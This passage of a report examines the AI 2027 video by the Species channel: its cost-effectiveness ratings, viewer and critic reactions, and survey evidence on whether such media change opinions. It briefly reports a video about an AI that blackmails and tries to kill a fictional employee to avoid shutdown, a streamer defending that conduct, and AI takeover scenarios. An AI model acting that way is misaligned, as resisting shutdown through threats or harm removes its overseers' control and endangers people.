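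Trazzi's comments give Abramovitch's fidelity rating for Spartz's content as 0.5 and suggest an audience rating of about 3. With these ratings, the AI 2027 video's 36 million viewer minutes become about 53 million quality-adjusted minutes if the rater fully agrees with the message, or 27 million if the rater half agrees. Someone who thinks that fear of AI takeover does harm might rate the message −0.5, which would make the total minus 27 million.

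The ratings can easily outweigh everything the study measured. Abramovitch expected audience ratings to fall between 0.1 and 100, a thousandfold range, and fidelity ratings between 0.01 and 10. Trazzi complained that Abramovitch rated Trazzi's YouTube channel 60 times lower than Miles's, although the second most popular video on Trazzi's channel was an interview with Miles.

Miles had the highest audience rating, 12, because of an informal survey in which Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, or at a local social event. Abramovitch admitted that this biased the sample toward San Francisco and AI safety, but argued that people who could go into technical safety work are the ones most worth reaching.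 On that view, a mass audience like that of Spartz's video counts for less per person.

The study's main defense against the charge of subjectivity is that anyone can copy the spreadsheet and enter their own ratings. Trazzi did so and first gave the TikTok clips 0.9 for fidelity. After another commenter doubted that anything on TikTok could deserve a score that high, Trazzi noticed that a respected podcast had only 0.5 and halved the clips' score. Chen was more confident in the ranking of the channels than in the value of a quality-adjusted viewer minute.

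### The hundredth minute

Species ranked near the top for cost-effectiveness. Abramovitch named it and the podcast Cognitive Revolution as examples of the best-performing group, channels that earn money from their content. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes also did well, while long podcasts and very short clips did not.

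Michael Dickens, a commenter, thought this result came partly from measuring in minutes. If the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, counting minutes gives long videos too much credit. Dickens ranked the channels again by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36 and Species with 35. Averaging the two measures left Species third, and a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme scores, put it second, just behind AI in Context. Species therefore ranks high even when minutes aren't counted, but all these rankings rely on the underlying cost and viewing data.

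Abramovitch accepted that the value of a view grows more slowly than its length, but thought the difference was small. One reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice but would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour. Those people would watch 300 to 360 million minutes in total, compared with 200 million for the short video, so Abramovitch could hold this preference even if each minute of the long video were worth at least a third less. The argument for long videos was that a one-minute clip changes hardly anyone's behavior. A commenter replied that a 30-minute video doesn't either, and that a short clip might lead YouTube or TikTok to recommend more on the subject.

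Spartz defended long videos by citing advertising prices as a fairly objective sign of a creator's influence over an audience. Advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. However, Spartz's longest video was about four times as long as the shortest and earned only 1.75 times as much per view. Spartz suspected that YouTube shows fewer advertisements per minute in long videos, in which case the difference would be weak evidence about persuasion.

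The host of Doom Debates, a small channel, objected that judging young channels on past results ignores the chance that they will suddenly grow. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would argue for an optimistic forecast. The study's figures date from around September 10, three weeks before Spartz released the "Attempted Murder" video, so they leave out what was probably the channel's biggest success. They also leave out people who tried to start a channel and gave up, which makes video look like a safer investment than it is for a beginner.

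Another commenter compared counting viewer minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch largely agreed, saying that the real aims were outcomes such as career changes, protests and letters to the government, and that minutes were an imperfect proxy for the engagement that might lead to them.

Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* nevertheless used the figures to promote a training program for making more videos, citing an estimate that each dollar bought about 120 viewer minutes. Chen then co-founded the Frame Fellowship, which trained eleven creators in San Francisco from January to March 2026, with Species among the mentors. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content in eight weeks and reached an estimated 7 million views. The average was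 about 27,000 views per piece, roughly a hundredth of what Spartz's AI 2027 video had in its first two months.

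## What viewers and critics said, and whether opinions changed

The Species video has nearly three million views, but there is little public record of what viewers thought of it. No collection of its YouTube comments is readily available, and press criticism of it is scarce. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story about AI safety influencers, quotes Spartz, but about the channel's later work.

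The discussion event *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?* is the clearest sign of how people used the video. Its organizers offered the video as an alternative to reading the report, then asked participants how seriously to take the scenario and, if the answer was "even somewhat", what to do about it. The participants' conclusions are unknown.

Commenters on *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* debated how to value channels like Spartz's but hardly mentioned the AI 2027 video's content. The nearest thing to a review came from one commenter who thought that much of the material in AI 2027 videos in general amplified an idea many others had already covered. The commenter contrasted it with *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd that found its own way of explaining the danger.

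### A streamer and a conservative podcast

Two of the channel's later videos reached well beyond people who follow AI safety. In Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, the gaming streamer Asmongold plays the "Attempted Murder" video and talks over it. Asmongold's first reaction is that this is "actually happening now". The streamer soon sides with the machines, saying that anyone facing death would blackmail the employee and that anyone who wants a high score cheats. Asmongold recalls a trip to play laser tag at about age eight, when the streamer's father pointed to the list of forbidden tactics and explained that this was how to win. Asmongold finds the resemblance to the AI unsettling, and later admits having expected such behavior to take at least a few more years.

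That admission suggests the video changed Asmongold's sense of how fast AI is moving. But Asmongold doesn't seem to notice that the employee was fictional, and the streamer's own title describes the AI as trying to kill "someone". One entertainer's live reaction doesn't represent millions of viewers, but it does show that a viewer can mistake the fictional employee for a real person.

In December 2025, the podcast American Conservative University rebroadcast the channel's October video, "POV: What You Would See During an AI Takeover". The notes to the episode, *What You Would See During an AI Takeover*, reproduce Spartz's description, including a notice that the channel earns a commission on sales of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rebroadcast isn't very surprising, because worry about AI companies crosses party lines. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that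 funds AI safety videos, told the Post that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. Both had endorsed a declaration about keeping humans in charge of AI, though endorsing it doesn't require expecting AI to cause human extinction.

Spartz told creators at an event in Berkeley that the "Attempted Murder" video flopped at first, with "blackmail" in the title. Spartz then changed the word to "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video became a hit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Spartz has since turned from industry news toward stories, because they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". If the video stayed the same, one word in the title accounted for much of its audience, which is a good reason not to treat its view count as a sign of agreement.

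### Is the scenario too fast?

Criticisms of AI 2027 apply to any faithful film of it. Gary Marcus criticized the scenario in an eight-minute BBC World Service film from August 2025, which illustrates it with AI-generated scenes. He called the story "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon". He liked that its vividness makes people think, and hoped it would prompt questions about regulation and treaties. The narrator added that unnamed critics say the report doesn't explain how its AI agents make such huge leaps. They also point to driverless cars, which people expected to see everywhere ten years ago and which are only starting to have an impact in some cities.

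The complaint about leaps is a fairer criticism of the films than of the report. The report explains its leaps with estimates that critics can dispute, but the BBC film leaves out most of those estimates.

Other viewers doubted the technology itself. *Superintelligence?*, a student's critique on a University of Texas website, responds to an AI 2027 video, though it isn't clear which one. The student calls the scenario "wildly speculative" and names two obstacles: limited context (roughly, how much a model can understand and keep track of) and a plateau in computing power. According to a retrospective by 80,000 Hours (2025) on its videos, YouTube commenters on the AI in Context film objected that language models are mere prediction tools and can't reach superintelligence.

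These objections look much weaker at the end of 2026. Kestin and Soares noted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) that AI systems have become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters predicted, and have made new contributions to theoretical physics. A system that predicts text can evidently also solve hard problems, so calling it a prediction tool doesn't settle how capable it can become.

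METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI itself. The leaps in AI 2027 depend on this kind of feedback. If a shortage of computing power were holding AI back, progress should be slowing instead.

The comparison with driverless cars is still somewhat relevant to the later part of the story, because the scenario's robot economy of 2028 needs machines that work reliably in the physical world, whereas AI research happens on computers. Faster progress also doesn't show that AI systems would want to take over, which is a separate step in the argument.

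In *The AI 2027 Scenario*, Steven Novella (2026), a neurologist who blogs about science and skepticism, took a position between those of Marcus and *AI 2027*. Novella thought the whole scenario unlikely but each of its basic elements plausible. Novella considered the timeline a minor issue and asked whether adding 20 years would make readers feel much better, but conceded that the amount of time matters because people could use it to look for solutions. Novella also rejected the view that AI is all hype, pointing out that critics once dismissed e-commerce in the same way.

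The Post reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Researchers can think this without considering the risk negligible. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

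Matt Reardon made a different complaint about the AI in Context film, that a story isn't an argument. 80,000 Hours, which made the film, came to partly agree. It explained that its first two videos had approached the central message indirectly, so a later one would go through the whole argument. The concrete format of *AI 2027* gives critics particular steps to dispute, but it doesn't help viewers much to judge how likely those steps are.

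### Fear without instructions

Many people object that such videos frighten viewers without telling them what to do. One viewer of the AI in Context film worried that students graduating after 2027 would decide there was nothing they could do. Printed warnings attract the same objection. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, published a warning that AI could end humanity. A commentator in Fortune (2026) admired Coxon for giving up shares in the company but complained that Coxon had mainly called on other AI researchers to act, leaving everyone else without a task.

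That film does direct viewers to careers in reducing AI risk, and 80,000 Hours says it also covers some criticisms and counterarguments. But another critic objected that the careers page led to jobs at companies trying to build AGI. In its retrospective, 80,000 Hours admitted that it wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure how.

Spartz accepts the premise of the complaint, writing in the comments on *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* that the important part was "not awareness but what people actually do". Spartz also argued that long videos are better than short ones at getting people to join a protest or discussion group. It is unclear what call to action, if any, the Species AI 2027 video included.

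*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the story relates to their own lives. In its summary, the Centre for Future Generations cites evidence that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as losing their jobs. On this view, the channel's video about unemployment might raise more concern than its AI 2027 video.

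However, the same paper lists films that did mobilize the public, including *An Inconvenient Truth*, *Blackfish* and *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war. *The Day After* also showed mass death, so a frightening subject doesn't have to paralyze an audience. But its viewers already knew that nuclear weapons existed and worked, while viewers of AI 2027 first have to accept that superintelligence is possible.

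Opponents of the AI safety movement have accused it of provoking violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is weak evidence that the book caused the attack, and the Post's account does not connect the attack to any film of AI 2027.

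### What happens to opinions after one article or video

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that could show whether the Species video, or any other film of AI 2027, changed minds. In such an experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to watch either the film or something unrelated, then question both groups immediately and again months later. The closest evidence comes from surveys about other material.

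Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in December 2022. They were American and Dutch adults from Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. Each person read a news article or watched a video about the dangers of AI. Before and after, they listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it.

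Georgiadis counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it higher. On average 40 percent did so, ranging from 26 to 64 percent for single items. Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles, which is encouraging for Spartz, but participants generally trusted YouTube channels less than mainstream media.

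The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes how the group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items. An item from *The Economist* made 52 percent of its audience more aware, compared with about 30 percent for two items from Fox News. Participants also trusted Fox less, and the researchers suggested that this explained the difference. With only 50 people per item, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 13 or 14 points, so the ranking of outlets is uncertain.

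Neither study had a control group. Participants answered the same questions just after an item about AI and extinction, so some may have added AI to their lists because it was fresh in their minds, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Both studies also measured only immediate effects.

This makes the group's best-known figure difficult to assess. The group's founder wrote in the comments on *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* that an average of 22 percent of people had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. Georgiadis's study cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Half of 40 percent is 20 percent, which is close to the founder's figure, so that figure may rest partly on the same assumption rather than on follow-up interviews. The founder also estimated that the group had converted about 1.8 million people,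 but acknowledged that the audience numbers behind this estimate, mostly newspaper circulation figures, might be too high.

The survey's 22 percent can't reliably be used to estimate how many people the Species video persuaded. Applying it to the video's 2.86 million views would give about 630,000, but survey participants had agreed to read or watch an item, while most YouTube viewers left before the end. Some people also watched more than once, and many who click on a video about AI takeover are probably worried already.

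A survey at a public lecture is better evidence of who changes their mind. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

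| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern suggests that newcomers are the easiest to persuade. If so, a mass audience like Spartz's would be more persuadable than an expert one. But Kestin and Soares's study had few newcomers and only ten experts, two of whom changed their answers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Even so, 61 percent of participants gave the same estimate before and after an hour of argument.

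In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 percent of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute explainer, and 56 percent became more supportive of federal regulation. Like the other results, these show that a short introduction can change people's answers immediately, but not how long the change lasts.

A creator could collect some of this evidence on YouTube. One commenter on *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* makes interactive video workshops in which participants rate the importance of AI at the start and the end. The share who compared AI to human evolution, rather than to the Industrial Revolution or the internet, rose from about 10 to 40 percent. The commenter suggested building similar questions into branching YouTube videos, since ordinary viewing figures don't measure what viewers believe.

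### Viewers who wrote to politicians

The strongest example of viewers taking action comes from another YouTube channel, Siliconversations. A commenter said one of its videos led to about 2,000 emails to elected representatives from 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. Fewer than one in 40 viewers may have written, because one person can email several representatives.

The commenter, who had spoken with staff at the advocacy group ControlAI, thought the Siliconversations video succeeded because its whole purpose was to get viewers to email their representatives. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations got more views but fewer emails. If that explanation is right, we can't use the Siliconversations result to estimate how many viewers would act after a 37-minute story about the end of humanity. No comparable count exists for the Species video,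 and 80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on whether its own films change behavior.

### National polls

Many Americans were already worried before the Species video came out. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 70 percent agreed. Kestin and Soares, who report the poll, used the same wording with their participants at Harvard before the talk, and 93 percent agreed. Only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed in a 2024 survey, so the result depends heavily on whom pollsters ask.

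People may worry about extinction but worry more about work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports research by the Seismic Foundation in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential worries about AI, below job losses and effects on relationships. The same article mentions surveys in which most Americans support government rules for AI, which they could want because of extinction risk or jobs.

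Opinion also shifts with the news. Among participants who had not yet seen the Existential Risk Observatory's material, about 6.9 percent named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and 12.3 percent did in April 2023, after ChatGPT had filled the news. The second group was entirely American, so the two groups aren't perfectly comparable, but the rise can't have come from the articles and videos in the study.

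By 2026 it was harder to separate the video's effect on opinion from other influences. The AI in Context film had passed 10 million views, and the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million. ControlAI had sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, though its host, Hank Green, still leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Many Americans had also used AI themselves or read about layoffs, lawsuits and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

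The Species video's audience was too small for any effect on opinion to show up in a national poll. Even if each of its first 2.86 million views had come from a different American adult, and every one of them had changed their mind, opinion among the country's roughly 270 million adults would have moved by about one percentage point. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Asking people whether they had seen the video wouldn't show whether it changed their minds, because those already worried about AI were probably more likely to watch it.
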